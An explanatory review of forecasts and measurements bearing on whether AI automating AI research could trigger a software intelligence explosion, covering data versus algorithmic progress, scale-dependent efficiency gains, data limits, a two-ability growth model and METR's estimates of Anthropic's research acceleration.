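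In Ord's rough forecast, automation first shortens the generation time, which accelerates progress. Once the generation time stops falling, growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, then levels off as the systems approach some limit. Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence that ability is approaching a vertical asymptote. If ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would still be finite at every future date.

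How short a generation can get depends on what the AI is improving. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but improvements to pre-training take months to have an effect, and developing a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks the fastest improvement loops would soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same. An unchanged model that kept redesigning its own scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, would be very unlikely to take off.

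Eth and Davidson reply that training could become faster too. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. They expect the need for retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which some software progress goes into shortening training runs, and their broad conclusion still held, although gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the next model more capable.

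### Data and breadth in the model

The growth equation has no separate term for data, which Davidson and Houlden count as part of software, alongside algorithms and scaffolds. If a company pays experts to write better worked examples, and a model trained on them reaches the old level of performance with less compute, *A* goes up. Davidson and Houlden attribute this gain to research labour and assume that AI researchers would continue to produce such gains. That assumption is reasonable for data they can generate and check on a computer, but much less so for data that someone has to collect from hospitals, factories or customers.

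Their estimate of how far software can improve also depends on data. They note that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, that is far too little data for a network of its size, and a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 times less compute. They acknowledge that the brain may follow a different law. If the Chinchilla law applies, some of the improvement available in a software-only explosion requires more data than a person receives in a lifetime.

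The basic equation also simplifies ability, because AI researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden convert a gain in intelligence into the number of extra copies that would speed up AI progress by the same amount. That number may not exist, however. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

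*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models two effects of better technology: it gives more AI research per unit of compute, and it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters before full automation, when people still slow part of the research. The model leaves out limits on training and experimental compute, so it can't show whether they would stop the feedback loop.

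Like Davidson's argument about data, most of these calculations begin with AI that can already do every part of AI research, so they reveal little about how much general ability or new data is needed to build such AI. Once the loop is running, general ability doesn't appear in the equation, and *A* can grow without AI becoming any better at medicine or law. Ord argues that even a system with unlimited effective compute might remain worse than people at work that no computer can reliably score, because current training methods work best where a computer can score the answers. He also lists training data among the possible limits on an explosion, because a very intelligent system could still lack the information needed to learn certain skills.

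## Experiments on where past AI progress came from

Forecasts of a software-only takeoff extend a trend that researchers call algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually estimate it the way economists estimate technological progress. The researchers measure how much AI has improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from extra training compute, and credit the rest to better algorithms. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used this kind of method to estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

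But the remainder also includes better training data and benefits that appear only because training runs keep getting larger. In a software-only takeoff, the runs would stop growing, and the company might have no new source of human text. If past progress relied on better data or larger runs, the historical trend overstates what AI researchers could achieve with better algorithms alone.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

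In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment that separates the effect of training data from the effect of the training recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on every combination. A recipe covers the design of the network and the method of adjusting its weights. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

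Models trained on different text can't be compared by how well each predicts its own, so Patel and Han used a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They then worked out how much less compute a newer recipe or a newer collection needed to reach the same score:

| | Reduction in compute, 2019 to 2025 | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
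| Newer data | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Data therefore contributed about three times as much as recipes. The last row is surprisingly low, since multiplying 3.7 by 12 gives 44. Patel and Han consider the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding separate effects for recipe and data explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains seem to overlap a lot, so a company that already has the best data may get less from a new recipe than the separate figures suggest.

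Both figures could change for larger models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from careful filtering, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites research in which filtering became less useful as compute grew, until the best policy was not to filter. The experiment probably also understates the value of the recipes, because much research on model design aims to prevent large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which are problems small models don't have.

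In this experiment, a dataset's measured quality also depended partly on its resemblance to the test. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their tests use ordinary English prose, so training on papers, opinions and code helps little.

### Millidge's argument and Ho's review

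The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a very similar experiment in August 2025, and said he would bet that data mattered more. He argued that a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really data progress. His main example was Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He relied on experience in the field and gave no detailed measurements.

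Patel and Han found support for Millidge's general claim, but they did not test the kinds of data he considered most important, which were synthetic mathematics and code aimed at the skills developers measure, and examples companies pay experts to write. Their collections are mostly different selections from the same web crawl. Millidge guessed that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

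If he is right, general ability has improved less than benchmarks suggest. A takeoff driven by research ability could still happen, because a company could aim its training data at AI research in the same way. But the takeoff would be narrower, since each further field would need its own targeted data.

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho tried to explain how progress could have been so fast. He guessed that software, including data and training after the initial stage, was becoming about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient. Ho found this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs.

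Ho considered Millidge's argument the best case for data, particularly the part about synthetic text and *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't help a company build something better than its best model with the same compute. Ho also pointed out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress.

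Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough breakdown of why Karpathy's nanochat costs about 600 times less to train than GPT-2, which it matches on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the chips 2.5, and better data 8. Data is the largest factor, but he chose these guesses to fit the total.

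### Improvements that grow with scale

Ho's other explanation was that some methods help more as training runs get larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where they tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment.

They first removed one improvement at a time from a modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy, a method called *ablation*. Most changes, such as a new way of representing the order of words, made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the standard network for language until the Transformer began replacing it in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested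 brought the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million weights. In both cases the error followed this formula:

$$L - 1.9 = kC^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the error in predicting text, 1.9 is the part of that error no model can remove, *C* is training compute and *k* is a constant. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. On these figures, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's efficiency advantage. A Transformer that is 8 times as efficient in a small experiment could be hundreds of times as efficient in a large one, without anyone improving it.

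The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between network size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a network about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla research of 2022 found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. The old rule wastes little compute in small training runs but increasingly more in larger ones.

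Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the compute of a notable model in 2023. The right-hand column gives each change's share of the total number of doublings in efficiency:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72 per cent |
| Correcting the balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16 per cent |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold | 12 per cent |
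| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100 per cent |

The total is very uncertain, because the experiments used around 100,000 times less compute than the models they are meant to explain. Even with the small-scale results held fixed, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction gives totals from 485 to nearly 36,000. An earlier version, which Gundlach and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, gave 6,930. The share that depends on scale has changed much less. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives it as 91 per cent in the first version, and it is 88 per cent in the latest, although the 91 per cent was for the larger training runs of 2025.

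The result also shows how an unchanged algorithm can seem to improve steadily. Suppose a company keeps training the same kind of Transformer with increasing compute. It seems to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM of the same size, but its advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer stays at twofold. A forecaster who used the LSTM comparison would mistake the effect of more compute for algorithmic progress.

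Scale may explain even more than the table suggests. The largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale is the *mixture of experts*, in which each token uses only part of the network. They count it as a twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, rising with compute. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale, because training has nothing to reinforce when a model is too weak to succeed at a task, but there are no good measurements of this.

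But scale can't explain all of AI's progress. Epoch AI observes in its review that AI improved during the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### The effect on the return to research

Forethought used Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved if training runs had stayed the same size. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did, doubling about every 7 months. With training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

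Progress at fixed compute was therefore about half as fast. Since *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, halving the first also halves *r*. This matters a great deal if *r* starts a little above 1. The table uses the growth equation with *λ* at 1 and a first doubling of six months:

| | *r* = 1.25 | *r* = 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.52 times |
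| First four doublings, in months | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | 6, 9.1, 13.8, 20.9 |
| Time for a thousandfold gain | 35 months | 61 years |

Progress that would have accelerated now slows with every step. Even 13 months may be too optimistic, because nearly all the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to Transformers. AI researchers would have to find something equally important to keep up that pace.

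Other corrections raise *r*. Many estimates assume that efficiency triples each year. If Ho is right that it rises tenfold, the growth rate is about twice as high, which would roughly cancel the reduction for scale. Some forecasts also already include part of that reduction. Davidson and Houlden's final figure of 1.2, for example, includes a deduction for the lack of ever larger hardware, so halving it would count part of the effect twice.

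Ho concluded in the Epoch AI review that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought, but still possible. He put the chance of a roughly 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at about 15 per cent.

### When better algorithms stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the value of *r* would hardly matter:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

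In this formula, *C* is capability, not compute, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and *T* is training compute. Suppose *T* is 10. Raising *A* from 2 to 5 raises capability from 20 to 50, and raising it to 10 raises capability to 100. Capability then stops at *T*², because the company lacks the compute to take advantage of better algorithms. If the company doubled its compute to 20, the same algorithms could raise capability to 400.

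The formula is a simplification. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer beats the LSTM even in very small training runs, and some improvements work equally well at any size. But the formula shows how a takeoff could stall while AI researchers were still making discoveries.

The same authors reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their training runs were growing. Researchers had little reason to look for an algorithm that would need far more compute than anyone owned, or to keep refining models of a size they were about to abandon. If compute stopped growing, they could concentrate on getting more from a fixed amount.

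The NanoGPT speedrun gives this some support, since contributors made training about 31 times faster in two years with the target and the hardware fixed. However, part of that gain came from using the chips more efficiently, and much of the early progress relied on techniques researchers had developed elsewhere while compute was growing.

Josephson doubts that small experiments can reveal which methods will work well at large scale. A reply objects that the Transformer, the mixture of experts and a memory-saving method called multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10¹⁹ operations. Today's leading training runs are about ten million times larger. An improvement that helps most at large scale can still show up in a small test if researchers measure how the benefit changes with size.

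The mistake about network size and data is a counterexample. OpenAI's researchers made it partly because their models were too small, and finding it two years later took a series of expensive training runs. A company with fixed compute could still correct such mistakes at scales up to that of its largest runs, but it would have little use for discoveries that help only at larger scales.

Scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely, depending on when it begins. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if methods help more at larger scale, the gain available without increasing the budget may be greater when the budget is larger. Forethought adds that growing compute may make new kinds of improvement possible. An explosion that began after training runs had grown another 100,000-fold might therefore have many more discoveries available than one that began today. Past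 progress would then be weak evidence for either a high or a low *r*.

### The supply of human text

The data improvements that Patel and Han measured came mostly from filtering web text for quality. Developers can repeat this only so many times, because each round leaves less text. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide a one-time improvement, while companies can more easily produce new data for later stages of training, such as reinforcement-learning environments.

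Forecasts of when public text would run out date back to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The 2024 revision projected that the largest training sets would match the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers *overtrain* their models, which means training a smaller model on extra text so that it costs less to run.

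By 2026, the largest training sets were roughly as large as the supply of useful public text, if Patel's estimate of the sets and DePue's estimate of the text are right. The comparison is loose because training sets can contain repeated and synthetic text. AI has still continued to improve, and Patel and Han attribute much of the last two years' progress to reinforcement learning.

The forecasts also assumed that training compute would keep growing. If it stays fixed, the Chinchilla law is another reason to agree with Davidson that a growing quantity of text is unnecessary, because the best amount of text for a training run depends on the compute available. Once a company had chosen the best text, it would still need another source of improvement, which could be better algorithms or AI-generated data.

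Automated researchers might also be good at choosing training data. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements in data are easy to test, because a researcher can train models on different selections and compare them. AI could therefore speed up this kind of progress, although it would also use up the remaining improvements sooner.

### Training on the same text again

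A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text more than once. *q0* (2026) cites earlier research in which repeated text was nearly as valuable as new text for about four passes, and less valuable after that. Four passes would act almost like a fourfold increase in supply. If the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, that would support about 16 times as much compute, or roughly two years of growth at the recent rate of four- to fivefold a year.

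With enough compute, other methods can reduce the need for data further. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports experiments on only 200 million tokens, which is about as many words as a person takes in by adulthood, on Patel's estimate. The researchers repeated the text, used settings that discourage a model from memorising it, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. In the limit of very large models and very many of them, this matched the ordinary method with 5.17 times less data. The researchers then trained a single model, eight times smaller than the combined group, that kept 83 per cent of the benefit of combining.

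They predict that the saving would persist with more text, but nobody has confirmed this for a leading model. The saving is also much smaller than the difference in data needs between language models and people. The method replaces data with compute, and in a software-only takeoff that compute would have to be diverted from experiments or from running the AI researchers.

Time could be another constraint. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that getting the most from repeated text can take an impractical number of training steps. The steps have to happen in order because each one adjusts the weights that the previous one produced, so adding chips shortens training only up to a point. In Ord's terms, saving data this way could lengthen the generation time. The experiments covered models of up to 1.5 billion weights and at most 3 billion tokens, and the results may differ for mixture-of-experts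 models.

### Text written by models

Language models can produce any amount of new text, but training on it can make later models worse. Researchers call this *model collapse*. It happens because any sample of text leaves out some rare things, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover them.

Suppose an unusual expression appears once in every million tokens, and each model reproduces exactly the frequencies in its training text. The first model writes a million tokens to train the second. The expression has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in that text, in which case neither the second model nor any later one will learn it. If each model trains the next in the same way, the chance that the expression has disappeared after ten generations is about 84 per cent. The same thing happens to rare facts and unusual styles, so the text becomes steadily less varied.

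In this example, the loss depends on each generation's text replacing the text before it. If developers add the synthetic text to the original human text instead, every new model can still learn the expression. Larger samples also help, since an expression expected to appear 20 times is very unlikely to be missing.

Errors are a separate problem, as R-Zero's invalid questions showed. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) argues that synthetic text lacks the variety of human language and that its quality is impossible to verify in open-ended subjects. The second claim is too strong, because people and other models can check at least some of this text, but an essay is much harder to check reliably than a computer program.

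Synthetic text can improve a model when it contains something the model lacks. In distillation, a better teacher model supplies it. The leading model has no better teacher, but it can spend a long time on a problem, keep the answers that pass a check, and train its successor to reach them more quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this kind of transfer from longer to shorter thinking among the ways AI already improves training data. AlphaZero similarly trained its network on the results of a search.

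It is still unclear how far synthetic text can extend a general collection. Patel and Han did not test this, but said they had no particular reason to think the benefits of synthetic text were limited. They suggested taking a small amount of high-quality text and comparing training on it several times with having a model expand it into a larger collection, then training on the result.

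## A model that separates research ability from general ability

A shortage of suitable data might slow AI's progress in medicine without slowing its progress in AI research. The growth equation behind the software-only forecasts can't represent this because it has only one measure of AI ability. Cunningham and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses two, one for research ability and one for general ability.

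### What the loop needs

The model is a diagram in which each arrow shows that one quantity helps produce another. Higher algorithmic efficiency raises research ability, which speeds up algorithmic improvement, and this raises efficiency further. A separate arrow runs from efficiency to general ability, and another from general ability to economic output. No arrow runs from general ability back to research, so gains in general ability don't speed up the loop. The model holds training compute fixed.

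Each arrow has a strength, or *elasticity*, which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when the other rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around the research loop gives the loop's strength. Efficiency also has a direct effect on further improvement, because past discoveries can make the next one harder or easier to find. Algorithmic progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if the direct effect and the loop add up to more than 1:

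$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} > 1$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *Ȧ* is the rate at which it improves, and *C*₁ is research ability. If the sum is 1, efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year. If it is lower, growth slows. The software-only model is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − *β* and the loop has strength *λ*, so the sum exceeds 1 whenever *λ* is greater than *β*.

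General ability, *C*₂, does not appear in the condition. For it to accelerate as well, a longer sum has to exceed 1:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

The extra term, the *superelasticity*, measures how the pass-through from efficiency to general ability changes as efficiency rises. For example, a superelasticity of −0.5 means that each 1 per cent rise in efficiency reduces the pass-through by 0.5 per cent. The growth rate of general ability is the growth rate of efficiency multiplied by the pass-through, so general ability accelerates only if the growth rate of efficiency rises faster than the pass-through falls.

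An invented example shows how research ability can take off alone. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises research ability by 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in research ability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 per cent. The first sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so efficiency accelerates. Now let the pass-through to general ability start at 0.5, with a superelasticity of −0.5. The longer sum is only 0.7. If efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year, the invented figures develop like this:

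| Efficiency | Time from start | Yearly growth of efficiency | Pass-through | Yearly growth of general ability | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 years | 158% | 0.16 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 years | 251% | 0.05 | 13% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 years | 398% | 0.016 | 6% | 2.6 |

On paper, efficiency becomes infinite after five years, while general ability never gets beyond about 2.7 times its starting level.

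The longer condition concerns how the pass-through changes, whatever its size. If the pass-through in the example stayed at 0.05, general ability would at first grow by only 5 per cent a year. But its growth would accelerate along with efficiency, reaching 20 per cent a year once efficiency had risen a thousandfold. A weak link between AI research and other work therefore only delays a broad takeoff, unless the link becomes weaker over time.

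Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lack of data might weaken the link. Existing methods might take AI past human ability at optimising algorithms, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while other practical fields might run short of data. A shortage in those fields would leave the research loop intact, but data can also limit research ability. In the invented example, if a lack of good research data meant that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raised research ability by only 0.7 per cent, the first sum would fall to 0.96 and the loop would fizzle out. The model thus allows a takeoff in research without new data on other fields, provided that AI has enough data to keep getting better at research.

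### Estimating the strength of the loop

To judge whether the loop is strong enough now, Cunningham and colleagues return to a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They rearrange the condition so that the product of three numbers must exceed 1.

One number is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. Another is how much capability responds to efficiency. They estimate this at 6.5 from the relationship between models' ECI scores and training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute. Each doubling then adds about 4.5 ECI points. The last number is how much research effort rises with each ECI point, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

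If the return to research is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress from slowing. A doubling of efficiency makes the next model about 4.5 points better, so the loop accelerates only if a 4.5-point improvement more than doubles research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

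Nobody has measured this directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made software engineers faster. Anthropic staff who answered a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

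The survey and the ECI score concern different models, but the mismatch would have to be large to change the result. A fourfold gain reaches the threshold only if it came from a difference of at most nine ECI points.

### Doubts about the fourfold figure

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from staff's reports about themselves, which are unreliable. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers of this kind. METR (2026) also ran a larger survey of technical workers, asking separately about the speed and value of their work. Cunningham and colleagues take a gain of 1.4- to 2-fold from that survey.

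Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used Anthropic's code output instead. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Another reason to expect a lower return is that the condition depends on total research effort, which includes compute for experiments. If labour and compute have equal weight, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the return falls to about 4 per cent per point.

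The answer also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table uses the same formula, with research effort still growing threefold a year, to show how strong the loop would be in each case. It has to exceed 1:

| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
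| 1.4-fold | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes. But the figures differ by a factor of more than twenty, so the calibration can do little more than identify which measurements matter. Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote it, had already called it "very loose" and a first draft in a July 2026 note for METR.

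The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the table's scale, that puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. This is consistent with the paper's formula if AI has multiplied research effort by 1.3 to 1.6. Such an increase is plausible for early 2026 but hard to reconcile with the larger estimates from Anthropic.

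Cunningham and colleagues also describe how to calculate the return from spending. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. To reach the threshold, the company would have to spend between half and nearly all of its research budget on AI researchers. The trade-off figures are out of date, and companies don't publish how much they spend on running AI researchers, but the calculation shows why a better model has a small effect while AI does a small part of the work.

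### Why the return is probably rising

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had risen 100-fold in six months. If companies keep shifting their budgets toward running models, a one-point improvement in a model will add more to research effort than it used to.

An average over 16 points can hide such a change. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, a model too weak to help researchers much. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the recent return would already be at the threshold. They therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

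However, if companies are putting far more AI labour into research, as OpenAI's figure suggests, research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year. Unless algorithms are improving correspondingly faster, the return to research has fallen below 1, and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. The growth rates in the calibration mostly describe the years before coding agents.

The calibration also leaves out a second loop, in which AI makes finished models cheaper to run, so a company can afford to run more AI researchers. This loop could make progress accelerate even if the main loop were slightly too weak to do so alone. The paper treats the second loop as weak for now, since METR's agents gained little from extra spending on the NanoGPT speedrun.

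### Whether research is a separate skill

None of these numbers tests the division between research ability and general ability, because the ECI combines both in a single score. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity is close to zero, because ECI scores have risen by nearly the same amount with each of many tenfold increases in compute. If so, faster algorithmic progress would also speed up growth in general ability.

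That is some evidence against a purely narrow takeoff, but it comes from years when companies were also collecting new data and training models on new skills. A loop without that new data and training might behave differently. Benchmarks also tend to test work that is easy to score, so the index could keep rising while AI's progress at other work fell behind. The estimate also treats better algorithms as equivalent to more compute, which is doubtful if an algorithm's benefit depends on the size of the training run.

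The model has no arrow from general ability back to research, which is an acknowledged and strong simplification. Deciding which experiments are worth running may take judgement that people develop partly through other work, such as mathematics, engineering or managing a project. Adding the missing arrow can change the result. In the invented example, suppose that half of AI's usefulness in research came from general ability, so that research ability and general ability each had an effect of 0.4 on the rate of improvement. The sum would start at 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0, with no acceleration, and would fall to 0.86 by the time efficiency had risen tenfold, because the pass-through weakens. A shortage of data in other fields would then slow AI research too.

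Current systems leave much of this judgement to people. Naam notes that Anthropic's models collaborate on or lead more than 90 per cent of its research and development tasks, yet the company reports none that AI completed alone. Skilled people still set the direction and intervene when the work goes wrong. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

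But research judgement may improve with practice at research. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. Mythos Preview had broad training, like every other system in this debate, so the improvement could have come from general ability or from practice at research. To find out, a company would have to give two models the same research training, withhold general training from one, and compare how well they choose experiments.

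The division could also break down if narrow research led to broader general ability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm, which would let a model update its weights while it works. Such a model could learn an unfamiliar job from modest experience, so progress in AI research would quickly spread to other fields. In the model, this would be a sudden rise in the pass-through. In the invented example, if the pass-through rose from 0.05 back to 0.5 when efficiency reached 100, general ability would go from growing 13 per cent a year to growing 126 per cent a year.

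But agents that depend on quick scores could miss such an algorithm if its advantage appeared only after months of varied work. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that agents might keep producing measurable gains and still be poor at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments.

On balance, they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might lead to solutions to long-standing mathematical problems and to new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. In their July note, Cunningham and Whitfill add that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

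### Anthropic's faster progress

In November 2026, two months after the September version of the paper, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

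A doubling of speed does not by itself satisfy the paper's condition, which is that progress would keep speeding up even if staff and compute were fixed. Anthropic was adding both. A useful tool can also raise the pace of research once without causing further increases.

Even so, the doubling suggests that AI has made researchers much more productive. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled overall progress without faster growth in compute, it must have made algorithms improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Because easy improvements run out, she guesses that the necessary gain is now about tenfold.

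If labour and compute have equal weights, a tenfold gain in labour raises research effort a little over threefold. Over 16 or more ECI points, that is at most about 7 per cent per point, which is below the paper's threshold. The return on the newest models could be much higher. Anthropic staff told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort also doubled, the return exceeded the threshold as long as the newer model was less than 4.5 ECI points better. With equal weights, the gap would have to be under about 2.3 points. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the company.

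Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that sceptics criticised the redactions and pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, but that doesn't answer the paper's question of what would happen if compute stopped growing.

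The finding is also narrower than a doubling of general AI progress, because METR's estimate concerns "well-specified tasks". METR warns, according to Infobae, that an index of easily checked work may exaggerate the real improvement. A company whose progress was accelerating only in research, programming and mathematics could produce the same result.

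## AI 2027 and the measurements of 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario he wrote with Eli Lifland and others. In it, a leading AI company automates its coding, uses the automated coders to help automate the rest of AI research, and by December 2027 has AI that surpasses people at every kind of mental work. It is the best-known forecast in which research ability takes off first and general ability follows. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median estimate was already 2028.

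### From coding to every other skill

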